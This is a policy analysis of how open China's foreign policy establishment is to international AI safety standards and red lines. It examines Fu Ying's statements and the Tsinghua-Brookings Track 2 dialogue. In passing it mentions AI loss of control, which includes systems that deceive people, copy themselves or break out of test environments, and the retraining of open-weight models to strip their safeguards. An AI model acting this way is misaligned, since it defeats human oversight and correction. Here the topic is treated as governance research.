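# Is China's foreign policy establishment open to international AI safety standards and red lines?

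## Who speaks for China on AI, and what an expert's words can show

China and the United States are the two main developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers in both countries warn that such models could help attackers build weapons or break into computer networks. They also warn of loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot correct. A model from one country can do harm in any other, and since 2023 governments have met to discuss common rules. Some proposals are for safety standards, which are shared methods or thresholds for testing, reporting or managing AI risk, and can be binding or voluntary. Others are for red lines, which forbid a behaviour or use of AI outright.

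Several prominent Chinese policy experts support both ideas, among them Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Observers abroad sometimes conclude that China's foreign policy establishment is receptive to international standards and red lines. The establishment here means the officials who make and carry out foreign policy, together with the former diplomats, state think tanks and university centres that advise them. The claim about them comes in three versions, each stronger than the one before:

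1. They will talk about AI safety with other countries.
2. They will accept specific limits or standards that bind China too.
3. They will let outsiders check that China is complying.

Few people dispute that China is willing to talk about AI. Its diplomats have spoken on the subject in the UN Security Council, and in November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on frontier AI from a summit in Britain. But a government can talk for years without conceding anything, so "receptive" should mean that officials would negotiate and accept specific limits. Outside inspection is even harder to accept, because a government that keeps its promises might still turn inspectors away for fear of spies. Americans are suspicious too. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, when Chinese researchers argue that a proper safety assessment needs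 access to the AI system itself, people in Washington can easily interpret this as a request for American technology.

### Who decides

*Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?* (Mokry, 2025) describes Chinese foreign policymaking as highly centralised. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body, sets the strategic direction. Xi Jinping chairs the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which combines the views of the foreign ministry, the military leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet.

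AI complicates this because many agencies have a stake in it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, algorithms and data. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission handles planning and infrastructure. The state security and public security ministries deal with espionage and cybercrime, and the army has its own interests. Above them, Asia Society points to two members of the Standing Committee: Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who also sits on the Party commission over the CAC, and Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, who oversees economic planning and science. Their importance is partly inferred from their job titles, since outsiders cannot see whose advice Xi weighs most.

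The foreign ministry represents China in international AI talks, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* names Sun Xiaobo as the ministry's senior official for AI. But the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the other agencies. None of those agencies has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier models, a gap that Asia Society also finds in Washington. So even if every diplomat in the ministry favoured a limit on AI, the regulators, planners and security services could still delay it, and the diplomats could not overrule them.

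### Who advises, and how advice travels

*Whispering Advice, Roaring Praises* (Grünberg and Stec, 2024) counts more than 1,900 think tanks in China and sorts them by their closeness to the state. Official think tanks are part of a government or Party body. The China Institute of International Studies, for example, belongs to the foreign ministry and recruits its leaders from former ambassadors. Semi-official think tanks belong to universities and other public institutions. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), under the State Council, is among the largest. Private think tanks have the least direct influence. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) also comes up often, and *Beyond Government Channels* (2026), an opinion piece in Modern Diplomacy, describes it as an adviser to the Party. All Chinese think tanks work under political supervision. *Think Tanks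 in China's Foreign Policymaking* (Wu, 2025) calls this "guided autonomy", meaning that think tanks supply background and recommendations while the Party controls diplomacy.

The foreign ministry relies heavily on outside experts for AI, including those at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The institute's founding dean, Xue Lan, also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and its honorary dean, Fu Ying, founded Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The 2024 survey *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that the two centres share many staff, so a few well-connected people can sound like a much larger group. Their closeness to the foreign ministry gives their words some weight, but the ministry is one of the weaker players.

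Advice reaches leaders by several routes. One is the *neican*, or internal reference report, which scholars, think tanks and even news outlets write only for leaders. The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* explains that neican are appealing because they can go straight to a decision-maker without passing through each level of the bureaucracy. Leaders reply with *pishi*, handwritten comments in which they may approve an idea, ask for changes or order new research. Experts also sit on advisory committees, take on commissioned studies and occasionally brief the Politburo, as the computer scientist Gao Wen has done on AI. Almost none of this is public, so an outsider can rarely show that a particular paper changed a particular decision.

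The best-documented cases of expert influence on Chinese AI policy concern domestic rules. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, worked backwards from the text of two regulations to find where their ideas came from. Xi and Party ideology set the direction; scholars, journalists and companies supplied proposals; and the bureaucracy, chiefly the CAC, drafted the rules. In 2020, for instance, a magazine article that drew on research by Chinese labour sociologists described how delivery apps were putting riders in danger. A public outcry followed, and within a year regulators had written provisions on workers' schedules into the rules for recommendation algorithms. Technology companies also nudged regulators away from the word "deepfakes" and towards the blander "deep synthesis".

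International limits differ from the domestic rules, which grew out of the Party's own worries about online content and bound Chinese companies rather than the Chinese state. Mokry is a better guide to foreign policy, and finds that experts' influence depends on how close they are to the state and how much the leadership is asking for ideas. Analysts at institutes in Shanghai and Guangdong, far from the central government, influenced Beijing's position on reforming global economic governance because the Party was actively seeking think tanks' input from 2015. University scholars found it harder to influence policy after 2016, when Xi tightened ideological control over campuses, though some with strong official ties still had their ideas taken up.

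However, Mokry traced how ideas entered official rhetoric, and new language in a speech is far from a concession in negotiations. Demand for frank advice may also be shrinking. In SCMP's *China's think tanks need to do more*, experts said the groups advising Beijing were producing fewer "constructive comments" than before.

### Three words that cause trouble

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety", in the sense of preventing accidents and loss of control, and "security", in the sense of protection from enemies, including political ones. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The official English version uses "safety". *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) considers that translation roughly right, because the clause appears near passages on disaster relief,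 food and drug safety, and biological hazards. But the clause also directly follows a call for stronger cybersecurity, and official commentaries in the following weeks gave mixed signals about which risks the Party meant.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used the broader sense in September 2026. He warned in an article, summarised in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), that hostile forces were using generative AI to spread rumours and that this threatened China's "political, institutional and ideological security". Chinese regulation also uses the broader sense. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* explains that Beijing's idea of AI safety covers both systems that escape human control and politically sensitive content. Two delegations could therefore sign a sentence about "AI safety" with one meaning runaway systems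 and the other meaning censorship.

"Red line" (*hongxian*) has a similar problem. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and recommended red lines that AI developers everywhere, including those in China, should not cross. In Chinese diplomacy, though, the term marks what other countries must not do to China. Grünberg and Stec give Taiwan and Xinjiang as the typical subjects.

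"Bottom line" (*dixian*) can mean a minimum level of safety that developers must maintain. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, uses it this way when it describes China's work to make "the bottom line of security clearly visible". The term can also mean a condition that a government refuses to give up in a negotiation, such as Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. Readers therefore need context to tell whether a Chinese official who insists on a bottom line is offering a safeguard or ruling out a compromise.

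### What a public statement can be

Suppose a retired Chinese ambassador writes that the great powers should agree on limits for AI. The article may reflect what officials already think, since people with the ambassador's contacts often know which way a discussion is going. It may be meant to persuade undecided officials. Or it may be aimed at foreigners, to make China look responsible or to find out how other governments would react.

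If the ambassador is repeating a settled view, Beijing is receptive, but if the ambassador is still trying to win the argument, that is some evidence that Beijing has not yet accepted the limit. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes a good case that real persuasion goes on. Savvy experts avoid contradicting the Party, but they have considerable room to say what they think where the leadership has no fixed opinion. The essay also allows that some may talk about AI risk out of vanity, to join a global class of farsighted technologists.

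The case for reading an expert's words as a message to foreigners rests on the rules for think tanks, which the Party expects to carry its views abroad. Grünberg and Stec note that this expectation extends to Track 2 talks, which bring together non-officials who may report back to their governments. They discuss Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel at CISS, who wrote in the Financial Times and the South China Morning Post that China was holding Russia back from extreme measures in Ukraine. They leave open whether he was brave, Beijing was tolerating a useful contrarian, or officials had arranged the message, though they think officials are more likely to have shaped a text that appears in a foreign language or on a foreign platform. Mokry adds, however, that the same expert may shape policy, repeat official lines and speak to foreigners at once.

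### Five tests

Since motives are usually out of reach, it makes more sense to look at features of a statement that anyone can check.

Audience and language are the easiest things to check. Logogram doubts that Chinese scientists' warnings about AI are a show for foreigners, because many come from speeches given in Chinese to Chinese audiences, with no English publicity. The test is imperfect, and Grünberg and Stec caution that officials can stage domestic debate too. It works best as a comparison. FPRI's *Hearing on China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy* (2011) recommends noting any difference between what Chinese elites tell foreigners and what they tell people at home. The speaker's rank also matters. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) describes a ranking by Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, in which a statement's authority depends on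 its issuer's place in the hierarchy. Leaders' speeches, ministry statements and People's Daily editorials rank well above an article under a scholar's own name.

Specificity matters because a vague promise is hard to break. "AI must remain under human control" is compatible with nearly any AI programme, whereas a promise that named a capability, a threshold and someone to measure it would rule some programmes out. Chinese military goals can be similarly vague. Xi has promised "world-class forces" by mid-century, and The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* raises the possibility that senior officials themselves do not know what the phrase means.

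A costly signal is one that a government would be unlikely to send unless it meant it, because it gives something up. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds:

- Tying hands: a public pledge that would embarrass the government if it backed out.
- Sunk costs: money already spent, for instance on testing facilities.
- Installment costs: a price that falls due over time, such as continuing verification of AI systems or accounting for chips in data centres.
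- Reducible costs: an outlay that the government may later recoup, such as investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily.

By this standard, Beijing gives up almost nothing when an expert publishes an article, even if the expert gives up a good deal. Signals that require real sacrifice can also mislead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, and much of their reasoning applies equally to China. A sincere promise may later be broken because new leaders take over, because the current ones change their minds, or because AI has made the country so powerful that the penalty for breaking the promise no longer hurts.

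Official uptake means that experts' language or proposals appear in government documents. In September 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, called for AI to always remain under human control. In October 2023, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same words. Sheehan treats this as a step up from one ministry's soft guidance to a principle endorsed by the top leadership. The similar wording is decent evidence that the experts were heard, but the order of events does not prove that they caused the change, and the repeated phrase is vague.

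Later conduct is the hardest test to pass. The Asan Forum recommends judging China's intentions by what it says, builds and does. It cautions that Xi pledged in 2015 not to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but satellite images soon showed that China was militarising them. Friendly conduct also needs careful interpretation. China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration is weaker evidence of commitment than it appears. Sheehan points out that the text placed no new requirements on anyone and that Chinese officials were anxious not to lose their place in the discussions.

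### How far a friendly speech should move anyone

A small calculation shows why cost deserves so much weight. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a receptive government would allow a friendly speech on AI safety 90% of the time, and an unreceptive one 70% of the time, since kind words are cheap. Suppose also that a receptive government would make a specific concession 50% of the time and an unreceptive one 10%. Bayes' rule says how to update:

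odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if receptive ÷ chance of the evidence if unreceptive)

For someone who starts at even odds, the results look like this.

| What happens (invented numbers) | If receptive | If unreceptive | Odds multiply by | 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly speech | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 56% |
| No friendly speech | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 25% |
| Specific concession | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% |
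| No concession | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 36% |

The speech barely raises the odds that the government is receptive, while the concession raises them fivefold. Silence would be more informative than the speech, because even an unreceptive government usually says something favorable. The lack of a concession counts against receptiveness, but not decisively, since half of receptive governments in this example would not have made one yet.

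Twelve speeches that each multiply the odds by 1.3 would together raise them about twentyfold, but only if each speech is new evidence. If twelve officials repeat one approved line, their combined evidence is closer to that of a single speech.

### A dozen promising signals

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a July 2026 memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises the favourable case. MIRI is an American group that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. The memo has twelve entries, some from very senior officials. In a speech that same month, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 against reckless competition between countries. Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button". These statements are good evidence that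 Chinese officials are willing to talk, and that fear of losing control of AI has spread well beyond a few scientists.

It is much weaker evidence for anything more. Seven of the entries concern officials or government documents, and only one of those contains a specific limit, Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Beijing does not agree in any of the seven to let outsiders check its conduct. The other five entries concern experts and their institutions, and four of those feature the same scientist, Zeng Yi. One of the four presents CnAISDA as China's AI safety institute, but CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions and does no testing of its own. The same entry dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months after it was actually founded.

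The larger weakness is selection, because MIRI set out to gather statements that show a desire to coordinate. China's leaders, diplomats and scholars have given so many speeches on AI that a patient reader would almost certainly find a dozen friendly ones whether or not the government was receptive, so MIRI's collection hardly changes the odds that it is.

A fuller collection would have included the Party's old slogan that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, which Sheehan reports scholars and policy advisers often invoke when they discuss AI. A collection made two months after the memo could also have included Chinese responses to American AI executives who had called for a slower pace at the frontier. The Global Times called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering", according to CNA's *How China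 is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. That same month, however, a senior CAC official urged vigilance against frontier models that break out of their test environments, and the state-run China Daily objected that a safety framework without China would not be global, as a government that wants to be included might. Anthropic had also proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. CNA notes that China has not proposed anything similar and relies instead on developers' legal duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

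## Fu Ying's public argument for cooperation, 2020 to 2026

Fu Ying is probably the best-known Chinese advocate of working with other countries on AI safety. She has made the argument in print since 2019, but her proposals have not become more definite. Her most specific ideas date from 2020 and concern weapons, while in her later texts she mostly asks for cooperation.

### Her career and her access to officials

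Fu joined the foreign ministry in 1978. Her official biography, CISS's *FU Ying*, lists ambassadorships in the Philippines, Australia and Britain, then about four years as a vice minister. In 2013 she moved to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, where she chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee and served as spokesperson until 2018. She has also held posts at state think tanks. A 2019 conference profile, China Development Research Foundation's *Fu Ying*, lists her as chair of the academic committee of a global strategy institute at CASS.

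Fu Ying has retired from government. Her China-US Focus author page, *Fu Ying*, lists her as the founding chair of CISS. The scholar Da Wei directs the centre.

Some of her access is documented. CISS states that one of its purposes is to offer policy suggestions to decision-makers. Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls her a "policy entrepreneur" with strong government connections and believes CnAISDA has given her a more formal platform. But no public record shows which officials read her advice, how often she meets them, or whether she has ever changed a decision about AI. Foreigners who treat her as a private channel to the leadership are guessing, though reasonably, given her career.

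Fu also does not attend every important unofficial meeting. In February 2026 a delegation of former senior officials, including Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, flew to New York for Track 2 talks. CISS's *达巍随团赴美国出席中美高级别二轨对话第三次会议* (2026) lists Da Wei among the members, but not Fu. Her absence may not mean much, since she was at the Munich Security Conference that week.

### 2020: limits on AI weapons

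Fu's early position was general. In *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity*, Fu (2019) called for "common rules for safe, reliable and responsible AI" and for compatible ethical norms and industrial rules. She said very intelligent AI was still far off. She also objected that the United States was turning technology into a field of strategic rivalry, and warned that "decoupling" would push China to find other partners.

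A year later she was much more concrete in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), a pair of essays about military AI. John Allen, a retired American general, was then president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He and Fu had led the opening rounds of a Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and CISS.

Fu named three dangers. An AI weapon might hit more than its user intended, because it could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. An enemy might tamper with the data used to train a system, giving commanders false information. And machines that lack common sense might turn a clash into a wider crisis. These dangers come from machine error or enemy tampering, and Fu did not yet discuss loss of control.

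She rejected a complete ban on weapons that find and kill people by themselves. Governments would not agree to one, she argued, and militarisation was "all but inevitable". She wanted restraints within existing international law instead:

- Countries should prohibit decision-support systems that take no account of responsibility or risk.
- They should limit the damage that a strike by an AI weapon can do.
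- They should set a minimum level of human involvement.
- They should regulate how armed forces collect and label training data.

She also reported a Chinese proposal to grade weapons on a five-step scale of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated. Negotiators could attach duties to each step, for instance by requiring a human to approve every strike above a certain grade. But Fu did not define the steps, say where a prohibition should begin, or explain how one country would check another's weapons. Checking would be hard, because a software update could move a weapon up the scale without changing how it looks. Even so, negotiators could have used her list as a starting point, which most speeches on AI do not offer.

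Allen wrote that the shared conclusions belonged to the experts and did not necessarily reflect the views of either government. Fu was less careful to separate the experts' views from those of the Chinese government. She declared that "China is ready to work with the U.S." and cited two official proposals from that autumn as signs of good faith: Xi's suggestion of a G20 meeting on AI, and a data security initiative from Wang Yi, the foreign minister. As she described them, neither proposal limited weapons. She also urged the two governments to open official talks on AI norms, which suggests that she was trying to influence policy as well as explain it.

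### Paris, February 2025

By the time of the Paris AI Action Summit, ChatGPT had made general-purpose AI the main subject, and Fu's emphasis had changed with it. On 10 February 2025 she spoke at a side event of the Tony Blair Institute. In CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she sorts Chinese concerns into three levels: risks from using AI in areas such as finance and healthcare, risks from developing the technology itself, and geopolitical interference.

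Her most quoted line concerned the second and third levels together. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that people could keep AI under control if China and the United States cooperated, but that if countries stayed at odds, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, Zhao's South China Morning Post article on the event, reports that she called the chance of the machine winning in that case "high". The line does not appear in her December 2019 article, where she asks only whether the two countries will use technology to hurt each other. She may well have said it in 2019, but her published work from that year is weak evidence that she was already worried about machines escaping control.

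In Paris she did not ask for any specific limit. She came closest when she mentioned that China's Global AI Governance Initiative favours testing AI systems according to their level of risk, but she did not say which dangerous capabilities should stop a release or who should do the testing. She also left out the one specific limit Beijing had accepted, the nuclear agreement between Xi and Biden three months earlier, although it would have been her best example of cooperation that worked. Perhaps praising a deal with Biden seemed unhelpful a few weeks into Donald Trump's second term.

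Her complaints were more specific than her proposals. She accused the United States of consistently trying to block China's technological progress, and said this had poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation. She also said that "some major countries" were trying to shut down collaborative platforms, but did not name the platforms. She may have had in mind the American government's convening of an international network of AI safety institutes without China in November 2024. She insisted that China had an equivalent of those institutes in CnAISDA, which was then new.

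Fu complained about Washington's technology restrictions but never said that AI talks must wait until they are lifted. The conditions she did set were vaguer. Two days after the panel, in an interview published as China Daily's *Cooperation key to global AI development* (2025), she told French journalists that China preferred cooperation "but there must be mutual respect", and that nobody should use AI "to promote hegemony". According to the CISS account of her Paris remarks, she also called for respect for each other's "core interests and major concerns". In Chinese diplomacy, core interests include Taiwan, so a strict reading would make cooperation on AI safety depend on the hardest dispute between the two countries. But the phrase is standard, and she may not have meant anything so demanding.

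She soon turned the remarks into a newspaper article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), which dropped the reference to core interests and added a mention of a friendly telephone call between Xi and Trump. The CISS account says that China is paying close attention to the risks of "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, while the article refers to "generative AI", a much more ordinary technology. An editor may have misread the abbreviation, but someone who read only the article would get a milder idea of what worried her.

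### Are open models safer?

The same panel included Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks. He and Fu disagreed about open-source models, one of which had just made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous. Fu said that openness carries risks but helps people find and repair safety flaws sooner, and that it suits a Chinese belief in developing AI to benefit the people. She was more worried about the complete opacity of some large companies' models. Bengio replied that bad actors could misuse open models, though he accepted that openness makes problems easier to identify. Both accounts of his reply come from Fu and her centre. *Fu Ying says international cooperation only viable way to keep AI power*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua that the state broadcaster CGTN carried, included her defence of openness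 but left Bengio out.

Fu's argument resembles the usual case for open-source software, which is that anyone can inspect the code, report a flaw and install the corrected version. That case fits AI less well. Most "open-source" models are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outside researchers can study such a model far more closely than one they can reach only through a company's website, so Fu is right that secrecy makes checking harder. But a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack can keep the old version and retrain it to ignore its safeguards.

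Who is right therefore depends on how capable the model is. If it can do little harm, the benefit of thousands of extra testers probably outweighs the occasional misuse. But if it could help someone make a biological weapon, the harm from one malicious user with a permanent copy might outweigh that benefit. Fu did not say whether any capability would be too dangerous to release openly. Her answer would have been revealing because Chinese companies, as she acknowledged, mostly favour open models, so a limit on releasing them would hurt those companies more than American rivals that keep their models closed.

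### From autumn 2025 to Munich and after

Fu returned to weapons in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, a long essay from autumn 2025 that is mostly about a book by Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. The essay contains the most definite limit in any of her later texts, endorsing work by Chinese and American scholars on prohibiting the use of AI weapons against civilian infrastructure such as nuclear power plants and large dams. On verification, she offers no solution and only retells the book's argument. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually found ways to check each other's nuclear arsenals, but people can develop AI programs on any networked computer, which makes oversight extremely difficult.

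The essay criticises "the sitting U.S. administration" for restricting China's technology and showing little interest in joint governance. It is unclear which administration she means. She describes a White House meeting of May 2023 as recent, and her figures on joint research stop at 2021, so parts of the text may date from Biden's presidency. The last section opens with a tribute to Xi's thought on diplomacy, followed by a long list of China's official initiatives. This essay, too, omits the nuclear agreement of 2024.

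AI safety almost disappeared from Fu's argument at Munich in February 2026. *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference* summarises her reflections, which dealt with American pressure on Europe, Japanese hostility and China's chance to play a larger role. It mentions "technological cooperation" once, in a list of things China could advance. Yet AI safety was under discussion in the city that week, when CISS held a round of its dialogue with Brookings, partly on what "loss of control" means (CISS, 2026). Fu saw China's influence growing at the conference. Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist, instead described China as largely absent from the main conversations in a clip from GZERO Media (2026), and said there was "literally zero trust" between the United States and China on AI.

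Others at her centre made the detailed proposals that year. In June 2026, after the two presidents had agreed to start official talks, CISS published *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection on Chinese and American AI policy. Five CISS experts wrote the chapters, and the contents page does not list Fu.

### Where she departs from the official line

In early 2025 Fu was blunter than the officials around her. Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos, three weeks before the Paris summit, did not go as far as saying that the machines might win. But MIRI quotes him offering to discuss "robust rules" under the United Nations, which was more than Fu requested in Paris. Her talk of mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation was the government's formula for relations with Washington. Zhang (2026), in *Outlook for China-US relations remain bright*, reported that Wang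 Yi used the same words at Munich a year later and credited Xi.

By autumn 2026, officials were making most of Fu Ying's points. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned, in Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, that "threat narratives" and malicious competition would disrupt global governance. The next day, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), he called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and promised to hold "the bottom line of security", meaning a minimum level of safety. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, then addressed the Security Council, where he condemned exclusive "small circles" in technology, encouraged open source and insisted that humans keep the final decision in military uses of AI, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also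 opposed deliberate attacks on civilian facilities, though he did not single out power plants or dams as Fu Ying had.

Wang Yi came closest to an offer when he told two American visitors on 23 October that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Rules that apply globally would bind China too, so this is closer to being receptive than anything Fu said in Paris. Wang sits on the Politburo, the leadership body just below its Standing Committee, and his words carry far more authority than hers. But he named no rule and promised only to discuss.

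### What a retired diplomat's words represent

One reason to treat Fu's remarks as evidence of official thinking is that the state outlets Xinhua and CGTN reported what she said in Paris at length, which they would hardly have done if the leadership had found it embarrassing. Someone with her career also knows what the government will tolerate. Her warning that a divided world may lose control of AI shows at least that a well-connected Chinese figure is allowed to say so in public. Officials later adopted much of the same language, although they could have got it from many other people.

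However, Fu left the foreign ministry in 2013, well before frontier AI became a diplomatic problem, and officials can disown a retired colleague at any time. Sun Xiaobo now speaks for the ministry on AI, and did so in Shanghai in July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Fu's main texts on AI appeared in English, for readers abroad, so they fail the test of audience. AI is also not her main subject. China-US Focus lists ten articles she wrote between November 2020 and September 2025, and judging by their descriptions, only the one on Paris is about AI.

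When Fu repeats the official line, she adds little to what the foreign ministry has already said, but when she goes beyond it, as she did on weapons in 2020, she may be describing a position that officials have not accepted. Her bolder proposals are therefore most useful for suggesting what to look for in official conduct, such as whether anything like the five-step scale or the protected targets ever reached talks between the governments.

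## The Tsinghua–Brookings talks and limits on military AI

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese and American experts had reached the same conclusion months earlier, in the Track 2 dialogue that Fu Ying and John Allen first led. There is little evidence that the experts' work produced the presidents' statement, which would otherwise be the best example so far of Chinese advisers moving Beijing towards a limit on AI. American officials had pushed hard to get AI onto the presidents' agenda, Beijing gave up little by agreeing, and China has kept its distance from most of the wider limits on military AI that other governments have proposed.

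### How the experts worked

The dialogue grew out of a conference at Tsinghua in July 2019. In a 2025 Brookings webinar with members of both teams, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States*, CISS deputy director Xiao Qian recalled that Brookings approached Fu after a session on AI governance. The teams first met that October and have usually met in third countries. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, have funded the meetings. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden, later took over the American team. The Chinese team draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts.

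Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said its founders feared an arms race in which each country rushed unreliable AI into its forces because it thought the other was doing so. Some people also justified haste by assuming that the other side did not understand how AI fails and would skip the safeguards anyway. So before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems go wrong. That excuse became harder to use once each team had read the other's competent account of AI failures.

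The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios, such as an AI-enabled weapon firing by accident. She did not say which country had made the mistake, so neither team had to defend its own government. When the experts met in person, Chinese and American players sometimes joined the same side. The two teams also took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider thought their choices were informative because each team wrote about what it feared most.

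These methods are good at finding fears that both sides share but less good at producing limits, because a player can agree that nobody wants an accidental war without accepting any restriction on the weapons his country builds.

The dialogue's main published product is a pair of glossaries. Xiao said the teams were encouraged by the example of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion. Each team of AI experts wrote its own definitions for readers to compare, a less ambitious goal than agreeing on shared ones. The American half is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). The Chinese half, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), starts by defining "weapon". In February 2025 the teams proposed 20 more terms, this time about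 AI risks, and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). None of the American definitions is official.

Separate definitions are useful because they show disagreements that a joint statement could hide. The American experts wrote that "meaningful human control" over a weapon has three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough about the target and the situation to be sure that an attack is lawful; and designers have tested the weapon and trained its operators well enough for them to control it in practice. Under that definition, a soldier who approves every target a computer suggests, with no time to check any of them, does not have meaningful control, but a government with a looser definition could still claim that a human was in charge. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who worked on the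 glossary, said the teams discussed this term partly to find out why they understood it differently.

By 2026 the agenda had spread well beyond weapons. More than 40 members of the two teams met in Munich on 11 and 12 February for the fourteenth round. According to CISS, they worked on terms related to "loss of control", compared ways of grading AI risks, and discussed how terrorists and other non-state groups might misuse AI. They also discussed alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A year earlier, Ryan Hass of Brookings had said that the Chinese participants seemed more sceptical than the Americans that AI would match human abilities across the board soon, or at all. The Chinese team was still willing to spend the Munich round largely on what happens if people cannot control AI.

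The Brookings glossary describes loss of control as a context in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system", for instance because the system deceives people or copies itself. It does not specify how long this must last. This omission could matter if two governments promised to warn each other about any loss of control. If an AI agent broke out of its test environment for an hour before engineers shut it down, one government might report the incident at once, while the other might decide that its engineers had dealt with the problem and there was nothing to report. CISS did not announce an agreed definition after the Munich round.

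### From San Francisco to Lima

The two governments took up AI four years after the experts did. Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on it when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The delegations discussed the risks of AI and how the world should govern it, but issued no joint statement. Afterwards the American government said it had raised China's misuse of AI, while Beijing said it had objected to American technology restrictions. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the English edition of CISS's June 2026 collection, the centre's Sun Chenghao calls the Geneva meeting a cautious but meaningful step. Sun and Zhang (2024) had acknowledged, six months after the meeting, that it had left some people sceptical.

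The two governments planned a second round but did not hold it. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) links this to Donald Trump's return to office, although Biden did not hold the round either in his remaining eight months as president after Geneva. The new administration did not want it. Julian Gewirtz, formerly senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety.

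The most specific result of the Biden years came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that countries should develop military AI prudently. An American official told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to a briefing transcript held by the American Presidency Project. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, considered it an important first step, according to WBHM's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*. Sun goes further and calls it a clear red line.

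When Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, they did not define "human control", limit what AI may do before a leader decides, or arrange for anyone to check compliance. During a crisis, an AI system could read satellite data and report, with 97% confidence, that enemy missiles are on their way. A president with ten minutes to decide and no other source of information might then order a nuclear strike in return. Because a human made the decision, his government could truthfully say that it had kept its word, even if the software was wrong and there were no missiles.

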